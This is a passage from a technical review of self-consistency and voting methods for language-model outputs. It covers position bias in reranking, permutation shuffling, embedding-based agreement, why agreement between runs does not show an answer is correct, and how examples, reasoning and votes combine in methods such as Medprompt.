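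Not all of that loss is harmful bias. The first stage usually puts better passages nearer the top, so a reranker that favours early passages is using real information. This preference causes errors when the initial order is poor or arbitrary, as when someone pastes in a list sorted by date.

The direction of the position bias also varies between models. Tang and colleagues shuffled lists of 20 passages and recorded which pairs the model reversed from their order in the prompt. If position made no difference, these reversals would be spread evenly over the list. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle more often than pairs near the ends, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start. In Bito and colleagues' film recommendations, Llama 3.2 3B was more likely to promote films listed late. A fixed rule such as "put the important items first" therefore can't correct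 the bias for every model.

### Permutation self-consistency

Tang and colleagues' solution, permutation self-consistency, has the model rank the list repeatedly, shuffling it before each ranking. It then returns the Kemeny consensus of the rankings. Their experiments used 20 rankings. For long lists, the method does this within each window.

Suppose page A is better than page B, and a model ranks A higher 90% of the time when the prompt lists A first but only 30% of the time when it lists B first. If the prompt always lists B first, adding runs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If the order is shuffled randomly for each run, each page comes first about half the time, so A ranks higher in about 60% of runs and wins the majority vote given enough runs.

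Shuffling removes the effect of position and leaves the model's average preference, which may still be wrong. If the model put the better page, A, on top in 80% of runs with one input order and 10% with the other, A would be on top in only 45% of shuffled runs and would lose. Tang and colleagues prove that their method converges on the true ranking if each run orders some items correctly and the rest at random, but this condition fails when a model consistently prefers the worse page.

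The same example shows why raising the temperature is no substitute for shuffling. A higher temperature makes the runs differ, but if they all read the list in the same order, the bias pushes them all the same way. Tang and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0 to 0.75 within their own method, merging 20 rankings each time. This made little difference, except in a sentence-ordering task, where it hurt performance. They suggest that ranking a list doesn't offer several lines of reasoning to explore. That was reasonable for models that wrote the order directly, but it is less obvious for a reranker that reasons first, since its chains of thought can differ. Shuffling also works with current models that don't let the user set a temperature.

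Tang and colleagues tested the method on three sorting tasks with 100 lists each: ordering arithmetic expressions by value, ordering words alphabetically, and restoring the order of scrambled sentences from school mathematics problems. The table gives the Kendall tau correlation with the correct order, times 100, first for a typical single run and then for the consensus of 20 runs.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
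| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressions | 34.7 → 52.9 | 27.9 → 31.3 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 83.5 → 89.6 |
| Words | 55.3 → 74.2 | 74.6 → 81.0 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 89.9 → 92.0 |
| Sentences | 46.7 → 65.3 | 61.1 → 71.2 | 82.1 → 88.4 | 88.4 → 90.5 |

These models are now several generations old. Passage ranking is a more useful test than sorting words, which doesn't require a language model. GPT-4 reranked the top 20 passages from a strong first stage for two sets of web searches. A single call scored 73.2 and 72.0, almost the same as the first stage alone, while the merged rankings scored 76.9 and 78.5. When GPT-4 instead ranked 100 passages from BM25 in windows, merging gained less than a point on both sets. Merging five rankings gave about two thirds of the improvement from merging 20.

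RankVicuna, a reranker trained on shuffled lists, gained up to 1.9 points with a weak first stage and lost about half a point with the strong one. Tang and colleagues attribute the mixed result to the training, which had already made the model less sensitive to order. Losing information about the first-stage order may also have contributed.

### Later tests of shuffling

Tests from 2026 confirm that merging shuffled runs makes rankings steadier. They are less clear about whether it makes them better.

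Qiao and colleagues merged shuffled runs from each of two 7B rerankers. The first was an ordinary reranker. They trained the second on evenly distributed positions, with extra weight on the rarer movements between input and output positions. Merging helped both, but helped the second less. On one of two test sets, every individual run of the second reranker beat the merged ranking of the first, and on the other set 17 of 20 did. Training away the position bias therefore looks like the better choice for someone who can train a reranker.

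Bito and colleagues used a Borda count to merge rankings from three shuffled runs for film and book recommendations. They tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with 25 candidates per list. Merging raised the average Kendall tau correlation between rankings of the same list presented in different orders from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80. But NDCG over the top five places rose in only four of six cases, by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stability is also a poor measure of quality, since another method in the comparison produced the most hits in the top five but by far the least stable rankings, with correlations below 0.13.

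In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) measured the balance between popular and less popular items near the top of a recommendation list. For both 7B models tested, combining the rankings from four shuffles with a Borda count brought this balance closer to its target on a film dataset but moved it further away on another dataset.

Du also examined saving money by running two shuffles, then running more only if they disagree. Disagreement between the two runs correlated at 0.60 to 0.72 with disagreement in a set of four that included them. With four new runs, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28, so most of the apparent predictive power came from including the same two runs in both measurements.

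The order in which labels are listed can also affect a model's answer. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied small, fast models that read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They compared average accuracy with the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every order they tried. For their own 1.7B model, the gap between the two was 10.4 points. Averaging the probabilities over two, four and eight random orders cut it to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points. With eight orders, average accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 68.7%, so averaging improved consistency across orders more than accuracy.

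The gap seemed to grow with the number of options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in this strict test with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that decline comes from the test itself. Liu, Go and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options, so the API had to answer correctly 151 times instead of four.

They also tried measuring the model's preference for each position once and dividing it out, like the calibration described earlier for labels. This widened the gap slightly, to 12.5 points. They conclude that most of the bias depends on the question, so a single correction for all questions misses it.

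People who can only prompt a model still have to shuffle, but those who can modify it can use a method that needs less compute. Liu, Go and colleagues changed the attention so that each option could draw on the question but not on the other options, and gave every option the same starting position. This reduced the gap to zero in a single pass. With training, average accuracy stayed at 67.9%. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by the same three researchers as the recommendation study, applies a similar design to whole lists and reports near-perfect stability with competitive rankings.

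### Letting the model choose the most consistent text

Free text has too many possible answers to search for the one closest to the samples, so most methods choose one of the samples. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses, put them in a new prompt, and asked the same model to select the most consistent one. In one of their examples, each response gave a different list of names, and the model picked the response whose names came up most often in the others.

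The table compares this with greedy decoding, a random choice among the eight, and an ordinary vote where possible. For database queries, voting means running each query and counting identical results.

| Task and measure | Model | Greedy | Random | Vote | Universal Self-Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, accuracy | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| School mathematics, accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.4 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
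| Database queries, accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| Government reports, word overlap | PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | 38.5 | not possible | 40.2 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | not possible | 67.7 |

Universal Self-Consistency nearly matched the vote without any software to extract answers or run queries. The gain on summaries was small. When Chen, Aksitov and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the score rose further, from 40.2 to 42.4. Detail may matter more than consensus in a summary, or a longer text may share more words with the human-written summary it is compared with.

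The method puts a list in a prompt, so it could suffer from the same position bias as a reranker. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues shuffled the responses five times and found that accuracy on mathematics varied by only about 0.3 points. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual choices change. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose one of eight candidate database queries. After a shuffle, it made the same choice only 19% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Shuffling within groups and merging the results raised the rate of agreement to 29%. Some of the changes in choice may be harmless, since two of the eight queries can be equivalent.

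More samples don't reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy on school mathematics fell when the number of responses rose from eight to 16. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting, which an ordinary vote avoids by using software to count the answers.

### Agreement between embeddings

Software can also do the comparing if it first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ are:

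$$S_{ij} = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i \rVert\, \lVert z_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The simplest rule picks the text with the highest average similarity to the others, but this can favour a vague text. Suppose seven runs summarise what a customer wants. Four summaries mention a refund, two mention a replacement, and one mentions only that the customer wants the problem solved. In this invented example, the similarity is 0.9 between summaries that mention the same remedy, 0.3 between refund and replacement summaries, and 0.7 between the vague summary and each of the others. The rule picks the vague summary, which averages 0.70, over the refund summaries, which average 0.67 each, even though four of the seven runs agreed on a refund.

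Latent Self-Consistency reduces this problem by giving close neighbours extra weight. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, score each of $N$ responses by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

In the example, a refund summary now scores 4.31 and the vague one 4.06, so the refund wins.

Oh and Lee also trained the embeddings for this purpose. They add six special tokens after each response and use the model's internal states at those tokens as the embedding. Training makes the embeddings of responses to the same question more similar if the responses reach the same final answer and less similar if they don't. The model's weights stay fixed. Because the method reuses the computation from generating the response, it adds at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal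 Self-Consistency. It needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through an API.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with ten responses per question. The last column gives the share of questions, averaged over seven datasets, on which the method picked a response from the largest group. For long answers, GPT-4.1 identified that group.

| Method | Short answers, average score | Long answers, average score | Picked from the largest group |
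| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One response at random | 64.3 | not reported | 74.9% |
| Exact vote | 72.2 | not possible | by definition |
| Weighted word overlap | 70.0 | 63.8 | 80.3% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 67.7 | 64.8 | 79.1% |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 72.3 | 65.2 | 93.0% |

Universal Self-Consistency picked from the largest group of agreeing answers only slightly more often than random selection did. Latent Self-Consistency was much better at this, but its scores on long answers were barely higher. On TruthfulQA, Latent Self-Consistency picked from the largest group 93% of the time and Universal Self-Consistency 81%, but their answers were truthful 43.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. With Llama 3.3 70B, Universal Self-Consistency was ahead by almost two points. Oh and Lee suggest that such gains come from the judging model's own preferences rather than from agreement among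 the answers; a model that reads ten answers may notice which one is better.

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, use ordinary embeddings with no extra training. Their method, Embedding-Based Agreement, clusters the responses and returns the one nearest the centre of the largest cluster. The table gives accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

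| Responses | Llama 3.1 8B, embeddings | Llama 3.1 8B, model chooses | Qwen3 8B, embeddings | Qwen3 8B, model chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 87.3 | 85.2 |
| 64 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

The embedding method kept improving as the number of responses grew, while Universal Self-Consistency, which lets the model choose among the responses, peaked and then declined. But Universal Self-Consistency worked slightly better with a handful of responses from Llama, which matters in practice because few people will pay for 64 responses. On summaries, the embedding method increased word overlap by only about one point.

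Clustering the responses seems to help little. On competition mathematics, the response nearest the centre of the whole set did almost as well as the one from the largest cluster, and the response furthest from the centre did up to about 20 points worse than a random one. In these experiments, embeddings were mainly useful for avoiding outliers.

### What counts as the same answer

Each of these methods has its own idea of agreement:

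| Method | Two outputs agree when |
| --- | --- |
| Plurality vote | their final answers match exactly |
| Word overlap | they share many words |
| Universal Self-Consistency | a model reading them side by side finds them consistent |
| Embedding-Based Agreement | a general embedding model places them close together |
| Latent Self-Consistency | embeddings trained on final answers place them close together |

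Word overlap doesn't reliably show whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. A common measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two. Suppose a model summarizes a customer's message several times. The summaries "The customer wants a refund" and "The customer wants no refund" share four of six words, for an overlap of 0.67, but have opposite meanings. The first summary has an overlap of 0 with "She is asking for her money back", which means the same thing.

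An embedding should do better on the third summary, because it can connect "refund" with "money back". The word "no" is harder for it to handle. Liu, Go and colleagues tested a model that embeds a question and each answer option separately and compares them by cosine similarity. On questions of the form "which of these is not ...", it got 44.4% right, while a model that processed the question and options together got 68.0%. Their task was matching answers to questions, not comparing two answers, but in both tasks one small word can reverse the meaning while hardly changing the topic.

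Longer texts make this worse, since most of their content may have nothing to do with the point in dispute. For example, Oh and Lee's training data include two explanations of the purpose of a passage about memory and ageing. Both describe the same research on declining memory, but one concludes that the passage is meant to show a decline in young and old adults alike, and the other that it analyses the difference between age groups. These are different options in a multiple-choice question, so one explanation must be wrong, but a general measure of similarity would probably rate them as similar.

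Training an embedding model on final answers helps it choose among sampled responses. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.9% when Oh and Lee chose among its responses with a standard embedding model, and 50.4% after they trained that model on final answers. Latent Self-Consistency scored 52.6%, and an exact vote scored 52.5%.

A simpler fix is to compare less text. Ontalvilla and colleagues embedded either the whole response to a mathematics problem or only its final answer. Using only the final answers worked better and came close to an exact vote. Whole responses that reached the same result still differed in wording and in how they set out the reasoning. If the shop needs to know whether a customer wants a refund, it can ask the model for a yes or no alongside the summary and take a vote on the yes-or-no answers.

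### Voting on parts

It is tempting to go further and vote on every part of an answer separately. Suppose the shop pays compensation only if a parcel was late and the delay was the shop's fault, and three runs fill in a form:

| Run | Late? | Shop's fault? | Pay compensation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

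The majority form breaks the rule even though every run followed it. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce a cycle for the same reason. Majorities place A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each of these results is sensible on its own, but together they don't form a ranking.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, where they had models turn descriptions into flowcharts and similar diagrams. They counted how often each box and arrow appeared across the samples. In their example, two of three flowcharts contain a step that isn't in the description. A majority vote keeps the step and leaves the flowchart with two starting points, which the rules for flowcharts forbid. Their method instead searches the diagrams that satisfy all the rules for the one that best fits the samples. For the compensation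 form, this would mean choosing among the combinations the shop's rule allows. The three forms from the runs would then tie, because each differs from the other two by four answers in total, and the shop would need another run or a person to decide.

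## Why agreement between runs does not show that an answer is right

When five runs give a message the same label, that label can still be wrong. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with several models, treats labels with many votes as more reliable.

The argument for trusting agreement assumes that the runs are independent, that wrong answers vary, and that the model gives the right answer more often than any other. An older version, for votes between two options, requires that each voter be right more often than chance and that the voters' errors not be highly correlated (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). Repeated runs of a model are close to independent, but this helps very little because the other two assumptions often fail.

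### Independent runs can repeat a mistake

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives each of 100 messages one of two labels. It labels 80 of them correctly in 95% of runs and the other 20 incorrectly in 95% of runs, so a single run is right 77% of the time. Five runs agree on about 77% of the messages in each group, so only 80% of the unanimous labels are right. If every message had the same 77% chance of being labelled correctly in each run, 99.8% of the unanimous labels would be right, because five independent mistakes would be very rare.

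The runs in this example are independent, but they use the same message, prompt and model, so they share any mistakes these cause.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether agreement on wrong answers can be explained by how often the model gives each answer. For each question, they estimated these frequencies from other batches of samples. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared how much the simulated and real samples agreed when the vote went to a wrong answer. For five open Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the real agreement. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options, and 59% to 78% on AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems. The GPT-4.1 samples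 came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so different batches may have favoured different answers, which would account for the shortfall.

Five matching runs are too few to establish how often a model gives a label, let alone whether the label is right. A model that gives a label 55% of the time will still give it in all five runs in 5% of cases.

### How often wrong answers coincide

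Wang and colleagues expected mistaken chains of thought to reach different answers. Althoubi measures how far this is true with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five of six wrong answers are the same, their pairwise agreement is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.67. If the six are split evenly among three different answers, it is 0.20. A vote can easily reject the evenly split answers, but the five matching ones may well win.

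The number of labels limits how low the index can go. With three labels, only two are wrong, so the index for six wrong answers is lowest when they split 3 and 3, which gives 0.40. With two labels, all wrong answers are the same and the index is always 1.

Althoubi used the index to study how reasoning affects errors, comparing the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on. The study drew eight answers per question from each of eight model setups, 74,944 answers in all. Four of the setups were Qwen3 8B and 32B, each with reasoning off and on. In the table, a question is "at risk" if fewer than half of its answers were right. Each cell gives the figure with reasoning off, then on.

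| Benchmark | Options | Collisions, 8B | Collisions, 32B | At risk, 8B | At risk, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | open | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | open | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | open | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
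| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

Collisions rose in all ten comparisons, but four of the differences are uncertain (their 95% intervals include zero), and the comparisons are not independent because they cover only two models and five datasets. A reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and the ones it still misses may be the kind that attract a single wrong answer, which could explain the rise. To check this, Althoubi compared only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. Collisions still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

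Reasoning makes a wrong vote harder to overturn, but it also leaves fewer questions at risk. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share at risk fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. Most of the drop comes from mathematics. On the two multiple-choice sets, which are closer to labelling, the share fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6.

The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. Both the gain and the room for improvement were about three times as large with reasoning off, so voting achieved a similar share of the possible gain in each case, 31% with reasoning on and 32% with it off. The average share was 25% for both the four reasoning setups and the four non-reasoning setups. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models achieved a larger share,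 16% compared with 9%.

### When the most probable answer is wrong

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and this can happen on most questions while average accuracy rises. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly in 10%, 20% and 60% of runs, and its wrong answers to each question are always the same. Voting over very many runs lowers accuracy to almost 0% on the first two questions and raises it to almost 100% on the third, so average accuracy rises from 30% to about 33%.

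*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports this pattern on GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The percentages of harmed questions overstate the damage, because a question counts as harmed even if its chance of a right answer only falls from 2% to zero. Llama's accuracy was also close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the right answer seldom had much support among the samples.

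High agreement between samples was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

A vote can also be wrong when the samples hardly agree. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of at most a billion parameters on mathematics problems. On 3% to 10.5% of problems, the greedy answer was right but a vote over five samples was wrong, although in seven of eight tests voting corrected more answers than it spoiled. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Such a low count is common when the answer can be any number, but with three labels it can only happen in a 2–2–1 tie, and with two labels it can't happen at all. For a classifier with few labels, wrong answers with high agreement are the bigger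 concern.

### Agreement as a confidence signal

Agreement does carry some information about correctness. How much depends heavily on the model and the questions.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, the same data that Zhang, Tang and colleagues later used. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its results. Its votes were right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but its high-agreement answers were right 64% of the time.

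Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the option with the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They altered each question in ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, and scored how consistent the answers were. They found that 60% of all errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and that in 77.7% of these, all the variants produced the same wrong answer.

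That 60% is easy to misread. Nearly 90% of all answers were that consistent, so most errors would fall among them even if consistency were a fairly good signal. Error rates are more informative here:

| Consistency | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| all | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

High consistency is a weak guarantee that an answer is right, since keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by just a third. Low consistency is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong.

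A more accurate model can be wrong more often when its runs agree. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), another study of finance questions, Qwen3 8B was right 69.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 60.1%. Qwen gave the same answer in all eight resamples on 82% of questions, and Llama did so on 36%. Qwen was unanimous but wrong on 19% of all questions and Llama on 5%, so about 23% of Qwen's unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 14% of Llama's.

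In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. On short factual questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

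They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. When errors varied between samples, it ranked them above correct answers 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, this fell to between 36% and 54%, which is about chance or worse. The drop is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers picked errors with no variation and then tested a method that measures variation. But it shows that no refinement of the method will find these errors, since the sampled answers don't differ in meaning.

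The agreement signal was stronger in Althoubi's experiments. For the two Qwen3 models, a correct answer had higher agreement than a wrong one 92% to 96% of the time on MATH-500, but only 74% to 77% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Multiple choice limits the agreement signal because some right answers are picked by chance. Gemma 3 12B scored 38.6% on GPQA. If it could solve some questions and picked at random among four options on the rest, it could solve about 18% of them, and more than half of its right answers came from chance.

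Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem either. None of Althoubi's 280 combinations showed a significant gain, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. The datasets had only 83 to 500 questions, so Althoubi could have missed a gain as small as the 1% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. Althoubi did not test discarding low-confidence runs before the vote.

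### Errors that different models share

Votes from different models should help if the models make different mistakes, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats as the decisive condition for a panel to work.

The evidence on whether it holds is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote may still have beaten a typical model in the panel, and identifying the best model requires labelled questions. In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as independence would predict. Some questions are harder for all models, which would produce excess shared errors even without a shared bias.

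Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B. This figure isn't comparable with the 87%, because it includes questions that Llama got right. The answers were also short free text, so there was no fixed wrong option that both models could pick.

Tan and colleagues detected errors by passing one model's answer to a different model and training a small classifier on the internal states of both. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the chance of ranking a self-consistent error as more likely to be wrong than a correct answer rose from 79% to 87%. The method needs labelled answers and access to the models' internals.

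Panels of models helped in the two text-labelling studies described earlier, within limits. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, voting across models produced a gain of 0.07, almost as large as the 0.08 from voting across the human coders. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, however, a panel of five models agreed slightly less with the human consensus than a panel of three did.

### Smaller gains from stronger models

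Voting improves strong models' scores only slightly because their runs usually agree. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each model answered 1,037 questions from older tests and 77 from a newer one, five times each. The six larger models gave five identical answers on 89% to 97% of questions. On the older tests, voting raised their scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The two small models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of the older questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 and 4.9 points.

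Ku concludes that the large models' errors are deterministic, with the same wrong answer typically getting all five votes. This may be true of the errors that remained after the vote, but not of many first-run errors. GPT-5 got about 28 of the 1,037 questions wrong on its first run, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. This probably overstates the benefit of voting, because the first run scored only 97.3%, while single runs elsewhere in the study scored 98.6% to 98.8% on the same questions, close to the vote's 99.0%.

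*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) argues that the method's gains no longer justify the extra computation. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, using about 15 times as many tokens. With 20 samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. In both cases, another model read the samples and picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

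The gain of 1.6 points could equally support the opposite conclusion, because it removed four fifths of the remaining errors. Whether that justifies 15 times the cost depends on how much an error matters. In Ku's data, four extra runs on 1,037 questions make 4,148 extra answers. That is about 230 extra answers for each net error corrected for GPT-5 and 81 for the small Llama model, where the net figure is the number of errors the vote corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong.

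### What carries over to labelling texts

Most of these tests use multiple-choice or mathematics questions with an answer key, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a unanimous label for a customer message is wrong. The limit on how widely wrong answers can scatter still applies to these messages, because it follows from the number of labels. With two or three labels to choose from, all wrong answers fall on one or two labels, and voting depends almost entirely on whether the right label is the most probable one.

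Repeated errors have somewhat different causes in multiple-choice exams and labelling tasks. Exam writers design wrong options to attract people who misunderstand a particular question. A labelling task uses the same few labels throughout, so a model is more likely to repeat an error because it overuses one of them. For example, the small models called about half of the ordinary tweets sarcastic. If most runs give a tweet the same wrong label, the vote will choose that label.

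A misleading detail in a single text can also cause consistent errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that, on an economics exam, an irrelevant detail lowered models' accuracy but left their consistency over five repeats largely intact. The word "but" in a clearly positive message could similarly lead a model to repeatedly give the wrong label.

Runs can also agree because they all follow a labeling convention that the user doesn't share. For example, every run might label "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as a request for a description when its label in the dataset is "human". More runs won't show which convention the user wants, or whether careful readers would agree on the label.

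### When voting is worth its cost

Voting is worthwhile when runs often disagree, the correct label usually gets the most votes, and avoiding an error justifies several extra runs. The large Llama model in the metonymy study met at least the first two conditions, and its F1 rose by five points. A guard model whose runs disagree only 2.5% of the time does not meet the first condition.

A shop can find out by running the prompt five times on 200 messages with known labels. It should compare the vote's accuracy with the average accuracy of the five runs, because the first run may be unusually good or bad, as GPT-5's first run seems to have been. It should also count how many of the unanimous labels are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend a similar check before relying on consistency in a new field.

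Disagreement between runs is often more useful than the winning label. In the finance study, the least consistent 10% of answers contained 40% of the errors, so a person who reviewed only those answers would find errors about four times as fast as by reading at random. The study altered the questions between runs instead of simply repeating them, so someone who wants the same benefit should probably vary the wording and the order of the labels. Changing the order would also show when runs agree only because of a label's position.

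Stopping once the samples agree can also save money. In Ding's simulation, this used 60% fewer samples than drawing all 50, with the same error rate. The rule works as long as further samples are unlikely to change the agreed answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Someone still needs to check some of the unanimous labels by hand. If a person reads 100 of them chosen at random and finds six wrong, the shop can estimate that roughly 6% of its unanimous labels are wrong. It could not get this estimate by running the same prompt more times.

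## Using examples, reasoning and votes together

Examples, reasoning and votes can each improve a classifier, but the gains may not add up when a prompt uses all three. Suppose a direct prompt labels 80 of 100 messages correctly. Adding examples raises this to 84, adding reasoning instead raises it to 85, and using both gives 86. The examples are worth four messages on their own but only one if the model also reasons, probably because both techniques correct many of the same mistakes. The interaction measures the difference:

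$$I = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{reasoning}}) - (A_{\text{examples}} - A_{\text{neither}})$$

where $A$ is accuracy. In this case it is (86 − 85) − (84 − 80) = −3 points. If the gains added up exactly, it would be zero.

### Medprompt

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combined all three techniques in a method called Medprompt. GPT-4 first wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set, and Medprompt discarded the questions GPT-4 got wrong. For each new question, Medprompt found the five most similar remaining training questions and put them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answered five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt chose the most common answer.

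On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions with four options each, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Nori and colleagues credit 3.4 points to reasoning, 2.2 to examples and 2.2 to the shuffled votes, but warn that these figures depend on the order in which they added the techniques. The Shapley value is fairer because it averages each technique's contribution over every possible order. In the invented example above, it gives 2.5 points to examples and 3.5 to reasoning. Nori and colleagues did not calculate it because the number of combinations grows exponentially, but three techniques have only eight combinations, which is manageable on a small labelled sample.

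Accuracy also depended on who wrote the reasoning in the examples. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinicians and 86.9% with reasoning written by GPT-4. Choosing similar examples and voting therefore together account for the last 3.3 points. Using 20 examples and 11 votes raised accuracy by only 0.4 points more, although GPT-4 had to process almost nine times as many examples per question.

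### The same techniques on a reasoning model

A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. Five examples lowered its accuracy, and examples were generally neutral or harmful on the other medical benchmarks. Voting over shuffled options still helped on every benchmark.

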